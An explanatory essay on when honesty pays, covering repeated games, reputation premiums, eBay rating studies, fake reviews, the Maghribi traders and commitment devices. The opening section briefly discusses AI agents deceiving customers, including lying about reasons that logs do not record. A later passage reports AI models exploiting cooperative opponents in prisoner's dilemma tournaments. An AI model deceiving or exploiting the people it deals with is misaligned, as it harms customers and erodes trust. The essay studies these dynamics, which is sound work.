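### What tilts the race

What the detector can see probably matters more than how clever it is. A crewmate knows only what it has witnessed and what the others tell it. If it could read the game's log of every movement, it could disprove a false alibi, however fluent the impostor. A clever deceiver would then lie about things the log doesn't record, such as its reasons for being in a room. Reading an AI's internal states would expose some of these lies too, but a customer dealing with another company's AI agent usually won't have access to them.

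The race also depends on which side loses more from its mistakes. Dawkins and Krebs called this the "life-dinner principle" in 1979. A rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits. A referee who falls for a dive loses much less than the team that concedes the penalty, and so has less reason to improve. Deceivers that lose nothing by failing can also keep trying. If a trick works one time in twenty, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. Detectors, by contrast, may be harmed by excessive suspicion, since a crew that ejects an innocent member helps the impostors.

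Detectors can make up for weak individual judgement by sharing what they notice. Suppose each of twenty buyers has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a false claim, and any buyer who spots it warns the rest. If their chances are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will spot it. If all twenty use copies of the same AI model, they are likely to miss the same things, and that chance may be little better than 10 per cent.

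## When does a lasting reputation make honesty pay?

When a buyer warns others about a false claim, the liar loses future sales. If those sales are worth more than the gain from lying, honesty is the better strategy even for an agent that cares only about itself. Game theorists and economists have worked out when this holds, in terms of how much future business is at stake and how likely later partners are to hear of the lie.

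### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose that the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma keep meeting instead of dealing only once, and that after each round there is a chance *w* of another. Each honours its bargains until the other cheats, and from then on cheats every time. An agent that stays honest earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − *w*) in total on average. An agent that cheats from the start earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty does at least as well when

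*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here T is the payoff for cheating an honest partner (5), R the payoff when both are honest (3) and P the payoff when both cheat (1). The threshold for *w* is therefore one half. If *w* is 0.9, the honest agent earns 30 and the cheat 14. If *w* is 0.25, the honest agent earns 4 and the cheat about 5.3. If agents value later payoffs less than present ones, they need a higher chance of meeting again for honesty to pay.

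A partner that never forgives is the strongest deterrent, but a single mistake then ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, the rule that did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, starts honestly and then copies whatever the partner did last. A partner can exploit it by alternating between cheating and honesty, which earns 5 and then 0. Steady honesty earns at least as much only if *w* is at least two thirds, so a more forgiving rule deters cheating only when the partners expect to interact for longer.

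A population of cheats remains stable however long agents expect to keep interacting, because a lone honest agent does worse than the cheats in its first round with each of them. Honest agents can establish themselves if there are a few of them. When *w* is 0.9, an agent that uses the unforgiving rule earns 30 with its own kind and 9 with a cheat, while a cheat earns 14 with an honest agent and 10 with another cheat. If partners meet at random, honest agents do better than cheats once they make up more than one in seventeen of the population.

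Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of this game between AI models and simple programmed strategies. They used the same payoffs and a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance that a match would end after each round, so *w* was below one half only in the 75 per cent condition. They told each model this chance and asked it to maximise its score. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating, which sharply lowered their scores in hostile populations. The study used small models such as GPT-4o mini and ran each of the main tournaments only once, so it is weak evidence about how today's systems would play.

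### Strangers who know one another's records

Many sellers rarely meet the same buyer twice. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked whether cooperation could survive if partners never met again but sometimes knew each other's past. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and one player in each pair can help the other, which lowers its own payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. Some players, called discriminators, help unless they know that their partner refused to help the last time it was asked.

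A player among discriminators saves *c* by refusing. The next time it needs help, there is a chance *q* that its partner knows of the refusal and turns it away, a loss of *b*. Over a long enough life, helping therefore pays if *qb* is greater than *c*, or

*q* > *c*/*b*

If help is worth ten times what the helper gives up, more than one partner in ten must know the helper's record for reputation to sustain helping. Lives must also be long enough for the record to matter. Nowak and Sigmund put the minimum average number of rounds at (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*), where *b* is the value of help, *c* is what the helper gives up and *q* is the share of partners who know the record. When *b* is ten times *c*, the minimum is 1.2 rounds if everyone knows every record, 3 if one partner in five does and 21 if 11 per cent do.

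In further simulations, about ten onlookers saw each act, which is half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100. On average, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Even with full information, cooperation rose and fell. Once cheats had disappeared, players that helped everybody did as well as the discriminators and sometimes became common by chance, which allowed cheats to spread again.

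The simple rule is flawed because it treats every refusal alike. A discriminator that turns away a known cheat damages its own record, and strangers who hear of it may then refuse to help the discriminator. So whenever *q* is high enough to make helping worthwhile, helping a known cheat is also better than refusing. But if nobody refuses cheats, cheating goes unpunished. Something similar happened on the auction site eBay, whose founder urged users to leave negative comments when a trader deserved them. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, suggest that users were holding back because they feared getting a negative comment in return.

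A better rule excuses a refusal if the partner deserved its bad record. The economist Robert Sugden described such a rule, based on "standing", in 1986. It requires more information, since an observer must know both what an agent did and to whom. If each fact reaches an observer half the time, independently of the other, the observer knows both only a quarter of the time. Whether the partner deserved its bad record may also depend on whom it had refused.

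### The price of an honest seller

In a market, the reward for a good record is usually a higher price. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) assumes that no court enforces promises, that sellers place no value on honesty and that every buyer hears at once about any cheating. Sellers still always cheat if competition has driven the price down to the cost of production, because a seller that makes no profit on honest sales loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers who understand this pay only for the lowest quality, so nobody supplies anything better.

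The seller therefore needs a profit to lose. Let *m* be the premium, the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of an honest sale, and let *s* be what the seller saves by cheating. Let *r* be the interest rate per period and *d* the detection rate. A seller that cheats once gains *s* now, but with probability *d* it loses a premium of *m* in every later period, which is worth *m*/*r* today. Honesty pays if *dm*/*r* is at least *s*, or

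*m* ≥ *rs*/*d*

The threshold is the same for a seller that plans to cheat until buyers find out. Suppose an honest item costs 10 to make and a shoddy one that looks the same costs 4, so *s* is 6. Suppose also that the interest rate is 10 per cent.

| Detection rate | Smallest premium that keeps the seller honest | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 10.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 11.20 |
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 16.00 |
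| 0.01 | 60.00 | 70.00 |

If buyers value the good item at 15, the market for it works when they catch half of all cheating and disappears when they catch only a tenth. Researchers have studied how large such premiums are in practice, on auction sites and elsewhere.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the same premium and showed that it rises when defects take longer to appear and falls when the law sets a minimum standard. A long delay has the same effect as a much higher interest rate. At 10 per cent interest a year, a defect that takes five years to appear raises the premium in the example from 0.60 to about 3.66. If the law bans items that cost less than 8 to make, cheating saves only 2 and a premium of 0.20 is enough.

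The formula also assumes that a cheat sells no more than an honest seller would, but Klein and Leffler allow the cheat to expand while buyers still trust it. If it can double its sales for one period, the premium needed in the first row rises from 0.60 to about 1.33. If it can sell eleven times as much, no premium is high enough, because a higher price raises the profit from cheating as much as the profit from honesty. Few workshops could grow that quickly, but a seller of software might.

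### When the end is in sight

The thresholds above apply only if nobody knows which round will be the last. In a known last round, a self-interested agent cheats because it has no future dealings to lose. This is called last-round defection. The agent's partner expects it whatever happens in the round before, so honesty in that round earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Shapiro describes the commercial version of last-round defection as milking a reputation, in which a seller cuts quality to the minimum, takes the gain and leaves the market.

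Most people would expect two agents with a hundred rounds ahead of them to cooperate for a while. In 1982, David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained why they might. If there is a small chance that the other party is honest by nature, an opportunist can gain by behaving like the honest type. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) takes their papers as its starting point.

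In an invented example, a seller earns 1 from an honest sale and 2 from a dishonest one, and each buyer buys only if the chance of honest treatment is at least 50 per cent. All buyers see how earlier ones were treated, so one dishonest sale permanently exposes an opportunist. Every opportunist cheats in the last round, so the last buyer buys only if they think the seller is at least 50 per cent likely to be honest by nature.

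One round earlier, a 25 per cent chance that the seller is the honest type is enough for the buyer to buy. If an opportunist treats that buyer honestly one time in three, the buyer's overall chance of honest treatment is a quarter plus a third of three quarters, or one half. A buyer who then sees an honest sale raises the estimate that the seller is the honest type from 25 to 50 per cent, just enough to buy in the last round. The opportunist is willing to mix honesty and cheating if the last buyer buys half the time, because honesty now with a chance to cheat later is then worth the same as cheating at once.

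The required chance halves with each further step back, to 12.5 per cent, then about 6 and so on. If buyers start out thinking that one seller in a hundred is honest by nature, opportunists begin to cheat only in the last seven rounds, so in a game of 100 rounds the first 93 are honest. But if buyers are certain that no seller is honest by nature, no number of honest sales will change their minds, and opportunists cheat from the first round.

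Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended the idea to a seller that never leaves the market and meets a new buyer each time. They showed that a patient enough seller earns nearly as much as it would if it could publicly commit to honesty. Each time the seller is honest when buyers expected cheating, later buyers think it more likely to be an honest type. This can happen only a limited number of times before buyers start to expect honesty.

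### When reputation fades or backfires

Fudenberg and Levine's result holds even if buyers see the seller's conduct imperfectly, but Cripps and colleagues showed that the reputation effect is then temporary. Suppose an honest seller gets a bad review after 10 per cent of sales and a cheat after 80 per cent. If buyers think a seller is equally likely to be either, one bad review lowers their confidence that it is honest from 50 to 11 per cent. If they are already 99.9 per cent sure, it lowers their confidence only to 99.2 per cent.

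A well-established opportunist can therefore cheat now and then and lose almost nothing. But the damage accumulates, and five bad reviews in a row would cut buyers' confidence that the seller is honest from 99.9 per cent to about 3 per cent. Cripps and colleagues proved that buyers almost surely learn eventually that the seller is an opportunist, and that both sides then come to behave as they would have if buyers had always known. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns a very patient seller's average earnings from the start of the game. Reputations can last if buyers always have some new reason to be unsure what kind of seller they face, for example because the business may have changed hands.

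How hard a seller works to protect its reputation also depends on the kind of news that reaches buyers. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, found that when buyers learn mainly from good news, a seller's incentive to invest in quality falls as its reputation improves. When they learn mainly from bad news, the incentive rises, presumably because a trusted seller has more to lose from a scandal. The bad-news case favours honesty to the extent that buyers learn about lies through exposure, provided the exposure is clear enough to overcome their trust in the seller.

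Concern for reputation can even make an honest agent behave badly. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a mechanic whose customers cannot tell what their cars need. Suppose half of all cars need a new engine and the rest a tune-up, one mechanic in ten is a crook who replaces every engine, and motorists can see only a mechanic's past repairs. An honest mechanic who replaces three engines in a row, because all three cars need it, looks 47 per cent likely to be a crook. A fourth would raise this to 64 per cent.

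If motorists avoid any mechanic who is more likely than not to be a crook, a fourth engine replacement would end the business. Crooks never do tune-ups, so doing one would prove the mechanic honest. A patient, honest mechanic who wants to keep trading therefore does a tune-up even if the car needs an engine. Motorists who foresee this have no reason to come after the third engine replacement, so the third would end the business too, and by the same reasoning so would the second and the first. Ely and Välimäki found that this can destroy all the gains from trade, but that the loss is avoidable when customers also have long-run interests. Wolitzky (2024) calls this kind of misdirected effort "pandering" in *Lecture 10*.

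Forgetting past repairs does little to help. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* reports that when motorists remember only recent repairs, the market still breaks down if their memory is long. If it is short, the damage disappears only because the record contains too little information to affect their decisions. As with the discriminator who refuses a cheat, others can see what the mechanic did but not why. A record of whether the repaired cars ran well afterwards would help an honest mechanic more than a longer list of repairs.

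### Cheap new identities

Klein and Leffler assumed that a cheat could not start again in the same trade under another name. Online, getting a new name may take only a few keystrokes. Friedman and Resnick studied this using a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players meet at random, see each other's full records and leave the game with a fixed probability after each round. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate as long as the probability of leaving is at most one half, the same threshold as in the game between fixed partners. But if players can change names freely, a player can cheat, take a new name and meet the next partner with a clean record.

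Cheats gain nothing by starting again as newcomers if newcomers are treated badly. Friedman and Resnick call one such arrangement paying dues: a player with a good record may cheat a newcomer, who has to put up with it to earn a record. If one player in ten leaves each round, this lowers average payoffs by about 5 per cent compared with full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where a few players make mistakes or enjoy causing harm, no stable arrangement does significantly better.

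In practice, newcomers' dues take various forms. Sellers on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and when people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a record sent their cards first. Friedman and Resnick also describe an online support group for some 400 parents of premature babies. After a member who said she was a 15-year-old mother turned out to be an impostor, the group began to check that members were genuine, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

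An entry fee could replace dues, but it must be high enough to deter the richest cheat. Suppose that cheating an honest partner gains a player 1 unit more than cooperating, that a full life in the game is worth 10, and that each unit of the fee matters a hundredth as much to a rich player as to a poor one. The fee must then exceed 100 to stop the rich player from cheating and paying again, and no poor player would join at that price. Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary that issues each person one permanent pseudonym per community. Encryption prevents even the intermediary from linking the name to the person. Users who take such a name gain trust by giving up the option of a fresh start. The scheme depends on someone checking that each applicant is a real person who has not applied before.

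Shapiro's sellers also pay dues. A newcomer can charge only 4, the price of a shoddy item, while spending 10 to make a good one. It loses 6 on its first sale and then earns a premium of 0.60 on every later one. At 10 per cent interest, that premium just covers the loss if the seller stays in business for ever. A seller that leaves after ten more sales, one per period, recovers only about 3.70 of the 6 in present value if it is always honest, but all 6 if it cheats its last customer. In a market that relies on reputation alone, sellers who do not expect to stay long can therefore break even only by being dishonest at the end.

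## How much is a good reputation worth in real markets?

In the models, reputation keeps sellers honest only if a good record earns a premium worth protecting. Researchers can measure that premium on auction sites, because prices are public and every buyer sees the same record of a seller's past sales.

### One dealer under eight names

A seller with a long record probably also takes better photographs, answers questions faster and stocks better goods, so any higher prices they get may have little to do with their rating. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, dealt in old postcards and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He opened seven new eBay accounts with no record.

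Over twelve weeks the seller listed matched pairs of lots, such as two batches of Valentine cards, at the same starting price. One lot in each pair was chosen at random to be sold under the established name. The two lots appeared in different weeks so that bidders would not notice the match.

Under the established name, 63 per cent of lots sold, compared with 56 per cent under the new names. Of the 198 pairs in the analysis, the established name did better in 81 and a new name in 58. The other 59 were ties, and in 47 of those neither lot sold. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more for a lot listed under the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot.

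The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to about 19 per cent. It also depends on how the analysis treats lots that sold at the starting price, often to a single bidder, because such a price is weak evidence of what the market would have paid. A different treatment of these lots raised the estimate to about 19 per cent. Some of the premium may come from customers who already knew Swanson. Past buyers who had rated him made up 24 per cent of the bidders on his established name's lots, counted lot by lot, and 11 per cent of those on the new names' lots. Resnick and colleagues could not rule out that his reputation with past customers explained the whole premium.

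A second experiment tested the effect of bad ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. Swanson then listed 35 more matched pairs. The accounts without complaints sold 16 lots and those with complaints sold 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Buyers seem to have ignored useful information. In an earlier study, Resnick and Zeckhauser examined eBay sales from one day in 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 good ratings and a clean record, 0.71 per cent of sales led to a neutral or negative rating. Among similar sellers with one earlier complaint, the figure was 2.5 per cent, more than three times as high. But eBay's listings then displayed only a net score, and buyers had to click to see the complaints. Resnick and colleagues cite a study in which the percentage of negative ratings began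 to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003.

### What a hundred studies found

Resnick and colleagues also list fifteen other studies of how ratings affect sales on eBay, and the results vary widely. Golf club sellers with more than 675 good ratings earned about $46 more than newcomers on clubs that sold for $409 on average. In a study of coins, good ratings had no effect, but a third bad rating cut the price by 11 per cent.

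In 2021 Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens combined 378 estimates from 107 studies of peer-to-peer markets. They compared three measures of reputation (net score, good ratings and bad ratings) with four measures of success (price, price relative to a reference value, chance of sale and number sold), giving twelve averages, one for each pairing. Good ratings were associated with better sales and bad ratings with worse sales. The average effects were small. In an enlarged set of 406 estimates from 125 studies, nine of the twelve were statistically significant. These averages are correlations, which measure how closely ratings and sales move together, so they can't be read as a percentage premium.

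The studies' results varied far more than chance would produce. In the enlarged set, the link between good ratings and price was weaker for used goods than for new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because buyers have more reason to worry about the condition of used items. They suggest that used goods are often unique, so buyers compete for them and care less about who is selling. If so, the postcard premium may be lower than the premium for new goods. Good ratings were more strongly linked to the volume or likelihood of sales in China than in the United States.

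Studies with more observations found smaller effects of reputation on price. This can be a sign of publication bias, in which small studies are published mainly when they find large effects. An early test suggested some bias, but a later check, after more studies were added, found little evidence of it. Reputation therefore very likely does affect price, though the average estimate may be somewhat too high.

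A rating system can improve a market even when a good record earns a seller only a small premium. Jiao (2023), in *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets*, argues that a rating system may succeed by attracting and keeping a trustworthy majority of sellers, after which buyers have less need to pay extra for a good record. Saeedi (2019), in *Reputation and adverse selection*, estimated from eBay data that, without the rating system, low-quality sellers would gain market share and prices would fall. Swanson's new accounts were selling in a market that ratings had already helped to improve. The 8.1 per cent measures what one seller gains from a record there, which is less than the market as a whole gains from having records.

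### Sellers on their way out

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time. Their sales grew by 5 per cent a week until their first negative rating, then shrank by 8 per cent a week. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 163 after ten weeks of growth, or 43 after ten weeks of decline.

This penalty is far heavier than the one the postcard experiment found, but part of it may come from worse service rather than the bad rating itself. Cabral and Hortacsu observed bad ratings as they happened, and a seller who has begun to pack badly or ship late will get a bad rating and lose customers for the same reason. Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the complaints, but their 35 pairs are too few to detect anything except a large effect.

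After the first bad rating, later ones arrived 25 per cent faster and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, departing sellers received more bad ratings than their lifetime average. Sellers who cheat because they are about to leave would produce this pattern, but so would struggling sellers who make mistakes and then give up. Ratings alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. In an early draft, Cabral and Hortacsu raised the possibility that departing sellers return under a new identity.

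### Scores that hardly vary

Ratings help buyers only if good and bad sellers get different scores. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reproduces a graph of eBay sellers' percentage scores that has to start at 98 per cent, because nearly all sellers are above it. According to the post, a perfect rating system would produce the same picture, since nobody would buy from sellers with flawed records and they would disappear.

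Formal disputes suggest that eBay's ratings understate how often buyers are dissatisfied. In October 2011, eBay's American site handled 44 million transactions. Buyers left negative ratings on 0.39 per cent of them, or about 170,000, but opened disputes over 1 per cent, or about 440,000. Many dissatisfied buyers therefore complained to eBay without warning other buyers.

*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) used eBay's internal records to study buyers who left no rating after a sale. These buyers were disproportionately likely never to return. Nosko and Tadelis point out that one bad purchase can put a buyer off the whole site, so a dishonest seller also takes business from honest ones. They proposed a measure that counts missing ratings against a seller. Two sellers with 100 sales each and no bad ratings both show a perfect score, even if one has 70 good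 ratings and the other 40, though the second has probably disappointed more buyers. They also ran a controlled experiment on eBay to test the effect of showing buyers the better sellers first.

Buyers may also have kept quiet for fear of a bad rating in return, as Friedman and Resnick suspected. In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan found that the quality of the marketplace improved after eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings in May 2008.

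Scores can also drift upwards on their own, as Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden described in a 2022 paper on an online labour market. Employers don't want to harm the people they have hired, so they rate them slightly generously. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating will lose a worker jobs, so the next employer feels obliged to give five.

High scores can still be informative if buyers interpret them correctly. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model of buyers' rating behaviour to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions a seller's record identifies the seller's type with more than 95 per cent likelihood. This assumes that buyers know how rarely others complain and draw the right conclusion from each complaint, but the buyers in the postcard experiment probably never saw the complaints.

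### Who buys reviews

In its early years, eBay added the ratings a user received as a buyer to those received as a seller, so a newcomer could build a good reputation by buying cheap items and paying promptly. In an early draft, Cabral and Hortacsu predicted that better sellers had more to gain from doing this, because they expected to use the record for longer.

Later evidence on paid reviews points mostly the other way. A 2022 paper by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund. Sellers used the groups for many kinds of product, including some that had many reviews and high ratings. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose for a short time. By studying a period when Amazon temporarily changed how it policed reviews, the three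 concluded that the manipulation also had a large effect on sales.

When sellers stopped buying fake reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products. The sellers who bought reviews were thus mostly selling poor products, and later customers were disappointed. The gain in ratings fades as genuine reviews accumulate. In a hypothetical case, a product has 20 genuine reviews averaging three stars, and its seller raises the average to four by adding 20 fake five-star reviews. After 60 more genuine reviews averaging three stars, the average falls to 3.4. A seller who expects to withdraw the product before then loses little from the decline.

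Studies of restaurants and hotels suggest which businesses are more likely to fake reviews. In 2016 Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied the restaurant reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious, about one in six. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews if they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants, which depend less on Yelp for their reputation, were less likely to have them. Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so these are patterns in suspected fraud. In 2014 Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier used a method that didn't depend on a filter. They compared hotels' reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only guests who had booked through the site could. Independent hotels had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, and their neighbours had relatively more one-star reviews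 there.

### The Maghribi traders

Courts, card companies and the police also protect online buyers, so online ratings can't show what reputation achieves alone. The economist Avner Greif looked for evidence of that among the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean. They were Jewish merchants, many from what is now Tunisia, whose letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant would ship goods to an agent abroad, who sold them and sent back the proceeds. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the merchant could seldom check.

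In papers published in 1989 and 1993, Greif argued that the Maghribi traders formed a coalition to prevent their agents from cheating them. Members hired one another as agents, passed on news of misconduct in their letters, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a fellow member. His evidence includes the case of Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem accused around 1055 of embezzling a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he had compensated the victim.

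The coalition also lets merchants pay agents less and still keep them honest. Suppose an agent earns 10 a year more from this work than from any other, and could embezzle 40. If only the cheated merchant drops him and he finds another within a year, he loses 10, so he embezzles. If every merchant drops him and he would otherwise have worked for another ten years, he loses 100, so he stays honest. Without the coalition, merchants would have to pay him over 40 a year more than he could earn elsewhere to keep him honest.

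In 2012 Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this account. They argued that none of Greif's cases shows a coalition, that the traders used courts to enforce commercial contracts, and that they formed business associations with people outside the group. They therefore did not see the Maghribis as an example of reputation replacing law. Greif replied in the same journal that the two had misread documents and relied on unrepresentative examples, many of them lawsuits unrelated to long-distance trade. He used counts from the documents to argue that the law played only a marginal part in relations between merchants and their agents abroad.

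Greif has a point if he has classified the cases correctly, since lawsuits over houses or inheritances do not show how merchants controlled an agent in Sicily. But the absence of lawsuits against agents is weak evidence for a coalition, because merchants would rarely have needed to sue if the threat of a lawsuit deterred agents. Likewise, if the threat of ostracism worked, there would be only a few cases like Abun ben Zedaka's. Merchants probably used both threats, and a trader facing a court judgment would also have worried about his reputation. Even on Greif's account, the coalition depended on a fairly closed group whose members wrote to one another constantly, and few markets have such a group.

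### Guarantees in place of reputation

Platforms can also protect buyers directly. In *Reputation and Regulations* (2016), Hui and three colleagues studied eBay's introduction of buyer protection alongside a badge for sellers with good records. Buyer protection reduced the premium that sellers earned from the badge. Sellers' quality rose, low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, and total welfare increased by an estimated 2.9 per cent.

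The premium formula shows how sellers can become more honest even as the reward for honesty shrinks. In the earlier example, a seller saved 6 by supplying a shoddy item and needed a premium of 0.60 to stay honest if every buyer heard of the cheating. If half of all cheated buyers also get a refund from the seller, the expected refund at a price of about 10 is about 5. This guarantee cuts the gain from cheating to about 1, so a premium of about 0.10 is enough to keep the seller honest.

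This holds only if the seller pays for the refund. Cai and Jin examined the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay, and found that stronger buyer protection was associated with worse evaluations of sellers and slower market growth. In their model, protected buyers become less careful, which attracts opportunistic sellers and may induce them to cheat more. They conclude that protection may fail unless it also gives sellers a reason to behave better. This is only an association, so the weaker sellers may have come for other reasons, but the eBay and Eachnet results are compatible if eBay's guarantee cost dishonest sellers more.

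### Are the premia large enough to deter cheating?

The 8.1 per cent premium in the postcard experiment looks large compared with the extra risk of buying from a newcomer. In the 1999 sample, 0.71 per cent of sales by sellers with short, clean records went wrong, compared with none of 352 sales by sellers with long, clean records. Even if buyers lost the full price each time, a discount of under 1 per cent, about a tenth of the measured premium, would cover the difference. Buyers do not report every problem, and some would pay extra to avoid risk, but newcomers on eBay still seem to have accepted discounts well above the losses they caused.

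Whether a good reputation is worth more to a seller than cheating depends on how many buyers he can cheat before he loses it. Suppose a dealer sells 25 lots of cards a week at $15 each, and his reputation adds $1.20 to the price of each lot. His reputation is then worth $30 a week, or $1,560 a year. Suppose also that he saves $8 each time he sends worthless cards, that ten bad ratings would ruin his reputation, and that he would need a year to rebuild it. If four in ten cheated buyers leave a bad rating, he can cheat about 25 people before he is ruined. That saves him $200, far less than the $1,560 he would lose.

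The premium does not deter the seller from very occasional cheating. If he defrauds one buyer in a hundred, about four sales in a thousand bring a bad rating, which is close to the eBay average in 2011, and he gains only about $100 a year. The premium also does not deter a sudden large fraud. If he can sell 250 lots in a week before the first complaints appear, he saves $2,000 by cheating every buyer and is better off doing that and starting again under a new name.

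These numbers are illustrative, and Resnick and colleagues did not claim to know the real ones. They say a proper test would need three figures: the profit from each act of cheating, the number of sales needed to build a strong record, and the number of times a seller could cheat before losing it. On the evidence so far, a premium of around 8 per cent is probably enough to deter regular cheating by a small trader who wants to stay in business, but not by one who can expand quickly and leave.

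## What does an agent gain by binding itself to be honest?

If a card dealer can sell 250 lots before the first complaint arrives, careful buyers will not order from him, even if he means to post every card. They can see that he would profit by cheating them, but not whether he intends to. He could persuade them to order by making a commitment, a step that prevents him from cheating later or penalises him if he does. For example, he could let a third party hold the buyers' money until the cards arrive.

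The one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows what an agent can gain by binding itself to be honest. Suppose a buyer has to pay before a seller delivers. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 from an honest trade and 1 from no trade, but a seller who keeps the money without delivering gets 5 and leaves the buyer with 0. The buyer therefore refuses to pay, and both get 1.

Now suppose the seller will forfeit 3 if it fails to deliver. Cheating then brings only 2, so the seller delivers, and a buyer who knows about the forfeit can safely pay. The seller earns 3 instead of 1 and never pays the forfeit. The extra 2 is a trust premium, the gain available to an agent because others know it is constrained from cheating them. The seller can earn it without a past record or future customers.

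### Fewer options, better outcomes

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who claims that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his claim true, and the seller can only accept the offer or refuse it.

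That buyer gains at the seller's expense, but a binding promise can benefit both sides. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a company's legal privileges. The right is useful because few people would lend money to a company they could not sue. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both would be better off if the prisoner could give up the option of informing, but once free he would have no reason to keep a promise of silence. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to an act he could be blackmailed for, or commit one in front of his captor.

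A commitment brings no gain unless the other party knows about it. If the house buyer makes his bet in secret, he has only made it harder for himself to buy the house. The commitment must also be hard to undo. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Some promises are hard to enforce because nobody can see whether they are kept. An employer who can't watch for theft, for example, may have to treat a certain amount of missing stock as proof of it.

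People who cannot bind themselves sometimes have substitutes. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls that ancient enemies exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. People can also divide one large exchange into many small ones. If two people each promise a million dollars to charity on condition that the other pays too, whoever pays second is tempted to cheat. If they take turns paying $10,000, neither risks more than $10,000 at a time. A purely selfish agent would still skip the last payment, but it would gain far less.

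### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Schelling's examples mostly rely on something outside the agent, such as a court or a bet. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked whether an agent could gain simply by being the kind that keeps its agreements. He compared a straightforward maximiser, which breaks an agreement whenever it gains by doing so, with a constrained maximiser. The constrained maximiser keeps agreements with partners it believes to be constrained too, even in a known last round, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward one.

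*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) describes how Gauthier began with transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. Among these agents, constrained ones cooperate with each other and straightforward maximisers find nobody to exploit, so constraint is an advantage as soon as two constrained agents can meet. He then turned to "translucent" agents, whose dispositions others can recognise only some of the time.

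For translucent agents, the result depends on how often they make mistakes. Exploiting a partner pays 1 and being exploited pays 0. Mutual cooperation pays each agent *a* and mutual defection pays each *b*, where *b* < *a* < 1. A share *k* of the population is constrained. Two constrained agents recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. A straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained agent with probability *q*. In all other meetings, both agents defect and get *b*.

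Cooperation therefore raises a constrained agent's payoff by *a* − *b*, and exploitation lowers it by *b*. On average it earns

*b* + *kp*(*a* − *b*) − (1 − *k*)*qb*

A straightforward maximiser does better than *b* only when it exploits a constrained agent, which raises its payoff by 1 − *b*. On average it earns

*b* + *kq*(1 − *b*)

Constraint pays when the first expression is larger than the second. Dividing by *kq*(*a* − *b*) and rearranging gives Gauthier's condition:

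*p*/*q* > (1 − *b*)/(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *k*)*b*/(*k*(*a* − *b*))

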